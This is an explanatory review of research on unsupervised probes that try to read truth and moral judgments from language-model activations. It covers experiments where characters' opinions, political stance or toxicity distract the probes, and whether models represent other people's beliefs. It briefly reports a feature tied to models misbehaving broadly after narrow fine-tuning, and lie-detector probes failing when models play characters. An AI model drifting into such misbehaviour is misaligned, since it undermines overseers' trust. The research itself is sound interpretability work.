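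The pattern was similar with T5-11B, and on the datasets DBpedia and BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about short passages. It also appeared at all the layers of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues examined, so it was not due to their choice of layer.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied how often Alice gave her opinion, from zero to seven times, with additions such as "She says it's clearly positive." For Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention was enough for the probes to track her view. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, so the main test on that model used five. Even then, only some of the CCS probes tracked her view. They suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. The comparison is fair because T5-FLAN-XXL started out as T5-11B, but it involves only one pair of models. It also suggests that instruction tuning increases the repetition needed but doesn't remove the problem.

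Alice's reputation may matter too. Filan asked Varma how much of the effect came from calling her an expert. The experiments can't be used to determine this, because every prompt that included her opinion also praised her expertise. A character described without such praise might distract a probe less.

Varma raised a different doubt in reply. The prompt makes the model more likely to finish the last sentence with Alice's answer, so a probe that matches her opinion may have detected the word the model was about to produce rather than a representation of what Alice believes. CCS would have failed to recover the truth either way, but the two explanations differ on when it will fail. If the probe depends on the model's next word, a character's opinion should be harmless wherever the model is unlikely to repeat it.

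Smaller models showed a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports sentiment accuracies of 56 per cent for CCS, 68 per cent for PCA and 85 per cent for a supervised probe. Most CCS probes were near chance on the reviews, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion. So an opinion in the prompt can make a probe less accurate even when the probe doesn't detect that opinion. In the other five models, Alice often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Canavan and colleagues later found that a character's agreement with an answer still misleads most methods on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

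### An opinion that Alice never states

Few real texts state a character's opinion as directly as "Alice thinks it is positive". In the third experiment, the prompt describes how Alice tends to answer but does not state her answer to the final question.

The task is again to choose between two topics for a DBpedia text. The prompt starts with three examples answered by Alice, who gets them all right in the default version. In the modified version, she correctly chooses "album" for a text about a rock band's record, but picks the wrong option for texts about an audio company and a drinks company. The prompt includes the explanation that Alice is an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid saying "company". A fourth text follows, and Alice answers "Choice 1" in one half of the contrast pair and "Choice 2" in the other.

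Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that detected the topic would be right on every text, but a probe that matched Alice's answers would be right on the other topics and wrong on the companies. The second probe's overall accuracy would be 50 per cent whichever of its two outputs counted as "correct". Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the texts on other topics to decide which output counted as correct, and then checked the companies separately.

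On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company. These probes did well on the other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task in general. The remaining probes mostly gave the correct topic for companies too. All the probes used the same activations and differed only in their random starting weights, so whether a researcher got a probe for the topic or one for Alice's answers depended on chance.

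PCA and k-means mostly identified the correct topic. Farquhar and colleagues still consider them vulnerable because the plotted activations formed four clusters. A method could divide these either by the correct choice or by whether the text was about a company. The clusters are a reason for caution, but the accuracy of these two methods doesn't directly show a failure.

The other two models don't show the effect clearly either. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes were accurate on both companies and other topics. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that repeating Alice's position might change this, but they did not test it. On T5-11B, with both the default and the modified prompt, CCS was much more accurate on companies than on the other topics, where it reached only about 60 per cent, so it had probably learned to recognise companies and little else.

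The replication in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* contradicted the result more strongly. CCS was highly accurate on three smaller models despite the modified prompt. On questions about companies, none of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B matched Alice's answers, and PCA was 100 per cent accurate. The paper attributes this to Alice's habit being less salient in a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size.

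When asked directly, without a probe, however, the smaller models often answered as Alice would. Their accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent for Mistral-7B, from 97 to 17 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and from 98 to 39 per cent for Phi-2. CCS was designed for this situation, in which the model's answers are wrong but a probe still finds the right ones. The results also show that a CCS probe does not always detect the word the model is about to produce. One possible reason is that the probes used activations from about three quarters of the way through the model, and the change to Alice's answer may happen later.

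The evidence that implied opinions affect probes comes from one method on one model, where almost half of the probes were affected. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for stated opinions, but most moral opinions in stories are closer to implied than stated.

### Instructions from a professor

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and paired each with a true or a false answer. They labelled this answer "True" in one half of the contrast pair and "False" in the other, and added no opinion about it.

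The experiment used three prompts. The default one contained only the question, the answer and the request to judge it. The "professor" prompt began by saying that a Professor Smith had been told to read each question literally, research the answer carefully, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless completely certain. The "literal" prompt kept these instructions but left out the professor, in case mentioning a character made the difference.

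On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate with the professor and literal prompts than with the default one. Because the literal prompt also helped, the improvement did not depend on a character. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and most results on T5-11B were near chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected what the model knows, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter. One could object that the instruction is relevant because it specifies that "true" means literally true rather than widely believed. The model might then work out the answer more carefully, and the probe would be detecting a real change in what the model had computed.

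Results from the replication make this objection less convincing. The tests on TruthfulQA itself varied too much to support a conclusion, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* relies mainly on CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements that includes common misconceptions. The figures for Mistral-7B are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
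|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The instructions seem to have changed how prominent the truth was among the other things in the activations, which the unsupervised methods depend on. They did not add usable information about the truth, since the supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts. They didn't improve the model's own answers either.

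Researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing a plain prompt, because the plain prompt did worst here. They also couldn't have known which prompt was best without labels to check the results against.

### Could the probes be matching words?

Farquhar and colleagues note a caveat that limits how far the second experiment's result extends. When Alice thinks a review is positive, the word "positive" appears in her opinion and again at the end of one text in the contrast pair. The probe may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

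| Alice's word | Final word | Are the words the same? | Does Alice agree with the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Yes | Yes |
| positive | negative | No | No |
| negative | positive | No | No |
| negative | negative | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are identical. A probe that compared the words and a probe that represented Alice's belief would give the same answer for every review, so this experiment's accuracy scores cannot distinguish them. The versions for the other datasets have the same weakness, because Alice's opinion and the final answer both used "true" or "false" for BoolQ and "choice 1" or "choice 2" for DBpedia.

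Word matching could also explain the effect of repetition. Each time Alice repeated her opinion, she added another copy of the word to the prompt, which would make a match more prominent whether or not the model represented her belief.

This matters for moral probes because writers are more likely to show a character's view than to state it. If a story says "Maya thinks it is wrong" and the contrast pair ends in "It is wrong" and "It is not wrong", a probe that matched words could easily give Maya's view as its answer. But if word matching is the whole explanation, a passage in which she shrugs and turns another page of the diary would not distract the probe, since it contains no word to match.

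The explanation does not cover the random words, because "Banana" is never the same word as "positive". But that experiment makes a shallow explanation of the Alice result more plausible, because it shows that a combination of two words can dominate the activations even when nobody in the text believes anything. Varma told Filan that the two cases differ only in degree. In both, the model combines the final answer with something earlier in the text, which may be a character's belief or just a word.

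It also does not cover the changes in the professor and literal prompts, whose instructions were the same for every question and did not favour "True" or "False".

The implied opinion is the most interesting case because Alice never answers the fourth question. Her earlier answers contain the numbers "1" and "2", but those answers are the same in every prompt, so whether the final number repeats one of them depends only on that final number. Normalisation removes that difference. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla must therefore have used something less superficial than a repeated word.

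Alice's answer may still not have been her opinion. According to the prompt, she avoids saying "company" because she dislikes capitalism, and nothing suggests that she is mistaken about what the text describes. She presumably knows the topic and only her answer is wrong. A probe that gave the wrong topic for companies was tracking what Alice would say rather than what she thinks.

In one sense, those probes were right. The contrast pair ends with a sentence about which choice Alice says. If she always avoids "company", then the sentence in which she picks the wrong topic is the true one, and a perfect truth probe should accept it. Farquhar and colleagues wanted the probe to identify what the text was about instead. The experiment shows that a CCS probe can track something other than what the researcher intended, but it is weaker evidence that CCS tends to find someone's opinion rather than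 the truth.

A cleaner test would use beliefs the model has to infer, with no stated opinion and no example answers. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would find those beliefs. They mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including that Chinchilla was too weak to detect the pattern, that their code contained a bug, and that their hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still put the chance that CCS can find such beliefs at 90 to 95 per cent, and one said 75 per cent, but all were less confident than before the experiment.

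## Does the failure persist in newer tests and with value-laden claims?

The original Alice experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. In the clearest of them, the probe may only have matched a word in Alice's opinion with the last word of the text. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests that make such matching harder, using Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They also tested political statements and news comments, which already contain the distractor, and political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer.

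### Which labels could each method use?

Canavan and colleagues wanted to imitate tasks that are too hard for people to grade. The methods could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a Llama model trained only to predict text. They could not use information about the distractor or how many of the answers were correct.

| Method | Source of its labels |
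|---|---|
| Random probe, or a prompt with randomly labelled examples | Chance (the floor) |
| CCS, PCA, or a prompt without examples | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own earlier answers |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels for an easier task |
| Supervised probe, or a prompt with correctly labelled examples | Correct labels for the task itself (the ceiling) |

The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes bootstrapped prompting, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. The model first answers some questions without examples. Those answers become eight worked examples in a second prompt, and the answers to that prompt become 128 examples in a third.

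The prompting methods are a useful comparison because they don't use a probe. If a distractor misleads them too, the contrast pairs and the CCS loss can't be the whole cause.

### A professor's answer to a maths problem

Canavan and colleagues' first test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B contained a problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, and the claim that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. The claim was labelled true in one text of the contrast pair and false in the other. The version with a character added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

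The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Canavan and colleagues also tried two superficial changes to a randomly chosen solution. Changing its punctuation, for instance by replacing full stops with exclamation marks, left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and putting it in the past or future tense left most within 2 points.

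Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so an unsupervised method is more likely to find it instead of the truth. The order of the accuracy losses fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the ranking of the three features by salience comes from those same losses.

Another possible cause of the results is that the model took the professor's answer into account. That answer is evidence about the solution to a maths problem, and the model had to choose between the solutions without writing out any working. If so, a probe that tracked the model's best estimate of the truth would also move towards the professor's answer. Punctuation and tense provide no such evidence. The same ambiguity would affect a moral probe, since a wise friend's opinion may be a reason to reconsider whether an act is wrong.

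The test rules out the simplest form of word matching. The professor gives a number, while the two texts end in "True" and "False", so the final word never repeats the opinion. To detect agreement, the model has to determine which solution contains the professor's number, whether the claim favors that solution, and whether the final word marks the claim as true. The model could still do this without representing anything about the professor's beliefs, because the first step only requires comparing numbers.

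When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA only on incorrect solutions to the maths problems, the probes did as well as with a balanced set, or better. This was surprising, because normalisation should remove the information about truth when every training item has the same answer. Training only on correct solutions made the probes much worse. A list of moral questions that all have the answer "wrong" may therefore be less harmful than the theory implies, but it would be hard to know this in advance.

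### Political leaning instead of facts

The second test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated.

The test used two kinds of prompt, one about whether a statement was left-wing and the other about whether it was factually correct. With the stance prompt, the methods' answers agreed better with the stance labels than with the factual labels, as they should. With the factual prompt, the answers of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed better with the stance labels.

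As with "Banana" and "Shed", a probe can detect only how the stance combines with the final word. For example, it could give high scores to "True" after a left-wing statement and to "False" after a right-wing one. A reader who believed every left-wing statement and no right-wing ones would give the same answers. The probe may therefore be tracking the opinion of an imagined partisan, although no such person appears in the prompt, or it may be tracking a combination that represents nobody's opinion.

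Canavan and colleagues again attribute the result to salience. That explanation works well for CCS and PCA, which search the political statements for a prominent feature. It works less well for the easy-to-hard probe, which learned its direction from politically neutral comparisons of numbers but still sorted the political statements by stance. One possible reason is that the model itself tends to represent one side's statements as true, so even a probe that perfectly tracked what the model represents as true would appear to sort them by stance.

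With 8 billion parameters, the model may also not have learned the figures and events that many political statements depend on, which would leave a probe with little factual information to find. The success of the PCA ensembles suggests that the activations contained some factual information, but a method can match the facts better than the stance without matching either very well.

Separate evidence indicates that political leaning is easy to read from this model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions. The probe, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, had an AUROC of 0.935, meaning it scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5 per cent of the time. Chance would give an AUROC of 0.5.

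Tam then gave 84 prompts to the Instruct model and to the base model, which has no such training. The standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the Instruct model, so the variance was about 11 times as large in the base model. This may help to explain the result of Canavan and colleagues, who used a base model, because PCA finds directions with a large variance. It would also fit the finding of Farquhar and colleagues that an instruction-tuned model was harder to distract. Tam cautions, however, that the direction came from the Instruct model and may not mean the same thing in the base model.

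The opinions of political groups are also coherent enough for a model to predict them without survey labels. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label examples of the views of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. A model given these examples predicted further views with 81.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.0 per cent when the labels came from surveys.

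### Toxicity and other judgments of good and bad

The third test used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from a news site. The prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When it asked about sexual content, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual content labels, or better.

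The PCA ensembles that avoided political leaning in LIAR did not avoid toxicity here. Bootstrapped prompting was the only method that worked here, but it had failed on LIAR. A researcher without labels would not have known which method to use on which dataset.

Toxicity is closer to morality than political leaning is, because calling a comment toxic is a criticism. Other research suggests that judgments of good and bad are prominent in language models more generally. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares words on scales such as bad–good, slow–fast and bland–savory. The bad–good scale contributed most to the main difference between words, both in three sizes of Google's Gemma models and in ratings by people. The researchers chose the scales, though, so the result doesn't show that goodness is more prominent than everything else a model represents about words.

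Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to a moral probe. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose each of 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and ran PCA on the activations. At the layer they chose, the first component explained 26.3 per cent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

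Lu and colleagues then looked for a direction that separated true from false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along the first component from the value statements. The most prominent feature of the value statements was therefore something like the model's tendency to endorse a statement, which also applied to simple facts. An unsupervised moral probe might find this general feature and detect which moral claims the model tends to endorse. But Lu and colleagues analysed single statements instead of contrast pairs, and they picked statements so that the model would endorse about half of them, which probably made this component larger.

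### Confidence without a definite answer

In the fourth test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to happen. For example, one claim answered a question about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write a question for each claim and remove anything that could be objectively right or wrong. They then applied the methods to Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and the political claims scores in between.

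Canavan and colleagues measured this with what they call relative confidence. Write $G$ for the scores on maths, $P$ for the scores on political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of all the scores together when the two groups have equal weight. The measure is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the maths scores. Suppose half the maths solutions score +1 and the other half −1:

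| Scores on the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| Half +0.1, half −0.1 | 0.99 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 0.50 |
| All +3 | 0.18 |

The first row is close to ideal, because the political scores stay near the middle. In the second row, the method is as confident about politics as about maths. In the last row, it has mostly learned to tell political claims from maths solutions. A method could get a high value by spreading out the maths scores without ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, so Canavan and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked them.

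Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. At a value of 0.6, if the two groups had the same average, the standard deviation of the political scores would still be 82 per cent of the maths figure. The supervised probe, trained with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did much better. The activations therefore contained the information needed to treat the two groups differently, but the other methods did not use it correctly.

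The methods failed in different ways. The CCS probe largely separated maths from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same experiments, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. Each round of this method uses the model's previous answers as examples, so a slight initial preference for liberal answers could grow until the model always chose them. Shrivastava and colleagues had warned that simple methods of this kind might fail where people hold consistent and salient beliefs that are wrong.

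In these tests, the liberal answers come closest to showing a method report a group's opinion on questions of value, but they came from prompting rather than a probe.

Supervised probes can also give confident scores when they should not. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models with statements about invented things, such as the claim that a city called Staakess is in Marbate. The models could not have learned whether these statements were true. Probes trained to separate true from false statements still often classified them confidently, even with an added procedure that allowed a "neither" result. Probes trained on examples of all three classes did better. A confident score from a moral probe is therefore poor evidence that the question has a definite answer, or that the model has one.

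### Do ensembles or easy labels help?

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the methods. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would detect truth even if it was not the most prominent feature. Each ensemble contained 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or the leading PCA components. In the version without labels, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on most of the training examples.

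A vote of this kind can strengthen the wrong feature. If many of the probes partly track political leaning, the vote will tend to preserve that shared signal while canceling out their unrelated errors.

The other idea was to use easy labelled data to guide the search. In one version, Canavan and colleagues trained a single probe to minimize both the CCS loss on the hard task and its errors on the number comparisons. In another, they weighted each probe in an ensemble based on its AUROC on the number comparisons, with a probe at 0.9 counting about 20 times as much as one at 0.6.

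These methods helped only sometimes. The PCA ensembles were the only success on LIAR, and none of the new methods solved the problem on Civil Comments. The probe trained on both kinds of data failed on both datasets. Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes in an ensemble to give their scores equal variance, so that the most prominent directions would not dominate. This made the results worse on the maths problems with the professor. The method proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA on the same problems.

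Easy labels can only rule out a distractor if it differs from the truth in the labelled examples. Comparisons of numbers contain no political claims, so training a probe on them can't make it ignore politics. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a related problem with supervised probes. A true answer usually also follows the instructions, but not when a model is told to play a character who gets facts wrong. In a test where truth conflicted with following the instructions, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance. Separating truth from such distractors made probes much more accurate on the answers given in character.

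Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither methods that fine-tune the model nor consistency rules stricter than those of CCS. They also consider their mixture of maths and politics unrealistic, because the two differ so much that some methods learned to tell them apart. Settled and disputed moral claims would be harder to tell apart, so the CCS failure might not recur in a collection that mixes them.

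Such a collection would also need a different standard for confidence. Canavan and colleagues gave the political claims no correct answers, and relative confidence falls when a method confidently favors either the liberal or the conservative side. This makes sense for disputed claims, but a good moral probe should assign high confidence to the claim that torturing someone for fun is wrong. The test also can't show whether a method whose answers match liberal views has found a group's opinion or the right answer. None of the four tests compares a method's output with moral correctness, so they provide evidence about which features distract a probe, but not about whether a model represents moral correctness.

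## Whose moral opinions does a model represent, and is there anything else to find?

An unsupervised probe can find only what the model represents. For moral text, the model could represent the opinion of anyone whose view the text conveys. It is less clear whether the model could also represent moral correctness, because it may be able to predict what people write about right and wrong without representing which people are right.

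### Four opinions in one anecdote

Even a very short text can convey several people's moral opinions. Take this anecdote:

> Maya read Tess's diary while Tess was out, because friends should have no secrets. I was horrified. In my day, a decent person would have steamed open her letters instead.

Maya, the character, thinks reading the diary is fine, and her reason suggests she would think the same about opening letters. The narrator condemns reading the diary but recommends opening the letters. The author presumably disapproves of both and is making fun of the narrator. The intended audience must disapprove too, since readers who saw nothing wrong with opening a friend's letters would miss the joke.

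| Opinion holder | Is reading the diary wrong? | Is opening the letters wrong? | Text that depends on this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | No | No | What she says when Tess finds out |
| The narrator | Yes | No | The advice the narrator gives Maya |
| The author | Yes | Yes | Whether the narrator comes to a bad end |
| The intended audience | Yes | Yes | The comments that readers leave |

The author and the audience agree here, but they can also disagree. Someone trying to persuade parents to stop reading their children's diaries would be addressing people who think the practice is fine, and would probably argue instead of joking. An author can also hide an opinion. If the anecdote's author were a biographer who happily reads strangers' letters and only wanted to please a magazine's readers, readers couldn't tell from the text. A model could then represent only the implied author, the person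 a reader would take the author to be.

Different continuations depend on different opinions, so a model predicts text better if it tracks each of them. During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the penalty by one bit. Suppose the anecdote continues "When Tess found out, Maya said". A model that has tracked Maya's view will give a higher probability to her defending herself, while one that has tracked only the narrator's might give a higher probability to an apology. If the continuation is "My advice to Maya was", the narrator's view matters more, and the model should give a high probability to advice that mentions a kettle.

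A dataset's reference labels would probably mark both acts as wrong, in line with the author and the audience. A probe that followed the author's judgment would therefore look accurate. It would still look accurate if an experimenter changed Maya's opinion, because the author's judgment would stay the same.

There is some evidence that models take their audience into account. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person writing the prompt. This evidence is about what models write, though, and a probe depends on what they represent internally.

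### Do models represent other people's beliefs?

The most direct evidence comes from stories in which a character has a false belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each story ended with a statement, such as that the jug contains almond milk. They used labels to train linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which move information between tokens. They trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true and others to detect whether the main character believed it.

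Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Linear probes could not detect the character's belief in most heads, but they detected it with over 80 per cent accuracy in a group of heads in the middle layers.

Part of this difference may arise because one task is harder than the other. In Noor's story, the jug ends up with almond milk whether or not she sees the swap, so the truth of the statement depends only on which milk it names. Noor's belief, like Alice's agreement, depends on a match, here between the milk named and what she saw. She accepts "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she did not. Some heads evidently contain the result of this match.

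Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations. They took the direction for false statements that the character believes and added it to the activations while the model answered questions about new stories. Accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent when the character's belief was false, and fell from 95 to 85 per cent when it was true. Adding a random direction made almost no difference.

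Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined how Llama-3-70B-Instruct retrieves a character's belief. In one type of story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model is then asked what Carla believes her container holds. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story, and that it then uses the marks for Carla and her container to identify the second drink as the answer before retrieving the word "coffee".

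They tested this by replacing the activation of the last token with the corresponding activation from another story, where the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That drink appears only in the original story, so the transplanted activation must have encoded something like "the first drink". When they did it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself.

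A model that works this way can store the information and infer Carla's belief when the text requires it, so it doesn't need a permanent feature for what she thinks. Whether a probe can find a character's opinion may therefore depend on the layer and on the wording of the question. The contrast pairs for a moral probe usually use the question "Is it wrong?" without specifying whose view. In the Alice experiments, however, her opinion dominated the activations even though the question in the prompt was "What do you think?"

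Both studies used beliefs about physical things, which follow from what a character has seen. Maya's opinion follows from her outlook on friendship, so a model would have to infer it differently. Political opinions are a closer comparison. In its review of earlier work, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that political perspective corresponds to approximately linear directions in the activations. It describes models as mapping clues in the text, such as a person's demographic group, to that person's likely beliefs.

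### Is the model's own opinion a character's too?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained only to predict text has no opinions of its own and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of such a model. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, and the language model underneath as a simulator that can produce countless characters but has no beliefs or preferences. If they are right, a researcher who excludes the opinions of Maya and the narrator will not find opinions that belong to the model itself.

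They also argue that the model doesn't choose one character in advance. Their example is the game 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what it was. If the person regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, after the words "I was horrified", the anecdote's narrator could be a sincere defender of privacy or a fool. The sentence about steaming open letters makes the fool much more likely. Before that sentence, a probe might detect a mixture of possible narrators instead of one person's opinion.

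Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, so their account doesn't predict what a probe would find. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim more specifically that a model first learns to simulate many personas by predicting text. Later training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. To illustrate what the first stage requires, they give a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, they argue, a model must represent the beliefs and wishes of Linda, David, and the story's implicit author.

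Marks and colleagues review evidence that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in text. For example, one feature in GPT-4o becomes more active when training on a narrow task makes the model behave badly in general, and it is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. They caution that researchers may find shared representations more easily than new ones that arise in later training, which would make this view look better supported than it is. They are also unsure whether the Assistant persona explains all of an AI assistant's behavior.

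If they are right, a probe that avoids the opinions of everyone in the text may still find the Assistant's opinions. Finding them would help predict how the AI system will behave. But the Assistant's opinions come from the training text and the developer's later training, and they can be wrong about morality, just as Maya's can.

On factual matters, models seem to keep some information separate from the character they are playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it asserted but had little effect on its representation of truth. The state of the world could keep that representation stable as the characters change. A moral equivalent would also need something to keep it stable.

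### A handful of opinions or hundreds?

If a model represented only a few sets of opinions, researchers could list them all and identify the one they wanted. Burns expected this to be possible. A model reading an arbitrary question benefits from representing whether an answer is true and whether people would say it is true, but one particular person's opinion is rarely useful unless the prompt mentions that person. Huben's *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* describes Burns as expecting a very advanced model to have three features of this kind, representing the answers of humans, of an AI with good aims and of an AI with bad aims.

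Huben thought a language model could have hundreds of features that each represent a different outlook, such as a political or religious one. Language models are good at role-play, so they must capture much of the variety in human viewpoints. These outlooks would agree on some questions and disagree on others, and the majority could be wrong. Huben conceded that the model's knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted experimental evidence for that.

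Farquhar and colleagues also expected models to represent the views of many agents. They argue that advanced AI systems will simulate other agents, including some as capable as themselves, and that models can store a very large number of features by using directions that overlap slightly. A system might even simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one thing, because imagining being wrong is useful in reasoning. They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of simulated agents, but they tried and failed to think of a way to search for that difference.

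The disagreement is partly about what to count. Suppose a model has one feature for each of ten areas of morality, such as honesty, loyalty and the treatment of animals. On a question about animals, the animal feature is +1 if the text gives the usual answer and −1 if it gives the opposite, and the other nine features are 0. A linear probe that gives all ten features a weight of +1 will favor the usual answer to every question. If we change the weight for animals to −1, the probe will match someone with conventional views on everything except animals.

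Each of the ten weights can be +1 or −1, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ probes of this kind. For a question in area $k$, a probe with weights $w$ gives the two texts the sums

$$w \cdot \phi(x^+) = w_k s, \qquad w \cdot \phi(x^-) = -w_k s$$

where $s$ is +1 if "Yes" is the usual answer and −1 if it is not. Changing the sign of $w_k$ only swaps the two scores, which leaves the CCS loss the same. All 1,024 probes therefore have equal loss. The model has ten features and doesn't store any of these outlooks separately, yet a probe could find any of them.

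Something similar may be true of real models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and answer 240 questions in character. One question was how they viewed people who take credit for others' work. The researchers then applied PCA to each role's average activations. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70 per cent of the variance. The largest component measured how close a role was to the model's usual assistant character.

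So a model can represent hundreds of characters as positions along a few dimensions, but those dimensions may not capture the characters' moral opinions. A ghost and a consultant speak very differently, and much of the variance may come from style. Differences in moral views could lie in the smaller components that make up the remaining 30 per cent.

A model seems more likely to represent moral opinions using a moderate number of dimensions, with many possible positions, than using a handful of fixed opinions or a separate feature for every person. People disagree about morality in many ways, and each of these disagreements appears in text. But their views on different questions also seem to be correlated, since Mahbub and colleagues successfully predicted the opinions of Democrats and Republicans from a few examples.

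This would make the features easier to list but not to check. Burns suggested using questions that are too hard for people. A feature for human opinion should give scores near the middle on these questions, while a feature for the model's own belief should give confident ones. This test seems hard to apply to morality, because if people have no opinion on a moral question, the question may not have an answer, and a confident score could just as well be a mistake.

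### Does moral correctness affect text?

Suppose every almanac predicts an eclipse for 3.10, but it begins at 3.14. The next day's newspapers will report 3.14, because people looked at the sky, so a model would predict those reports better by representing when the eclipse happened than when everyone expected it. Now suppose everyone in a society wrongly approves of slavery. The next day's newspapers will still approve of it, so representing that slavery is wrong would not help a model predict what they say.

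Facts affect what people write partly through events and measurements that can contradict everyone's expectations. The example suggests that moral correctness may affect it only through people's opinions. If so, a model that already represents those opinions would not predict text any better by also representing which of them are correct.

We can state this more precisely using conditional mutual information, which measures how many bits one piece of information saves on average when the model already has others. Let $T$ be the next token, $O$ everyone's opinions, $N$ all the non-moral facts, and $M$ whether the act in question is really wrong. The claim is that

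$$I(T;\, M \mid O, N) = 0$$

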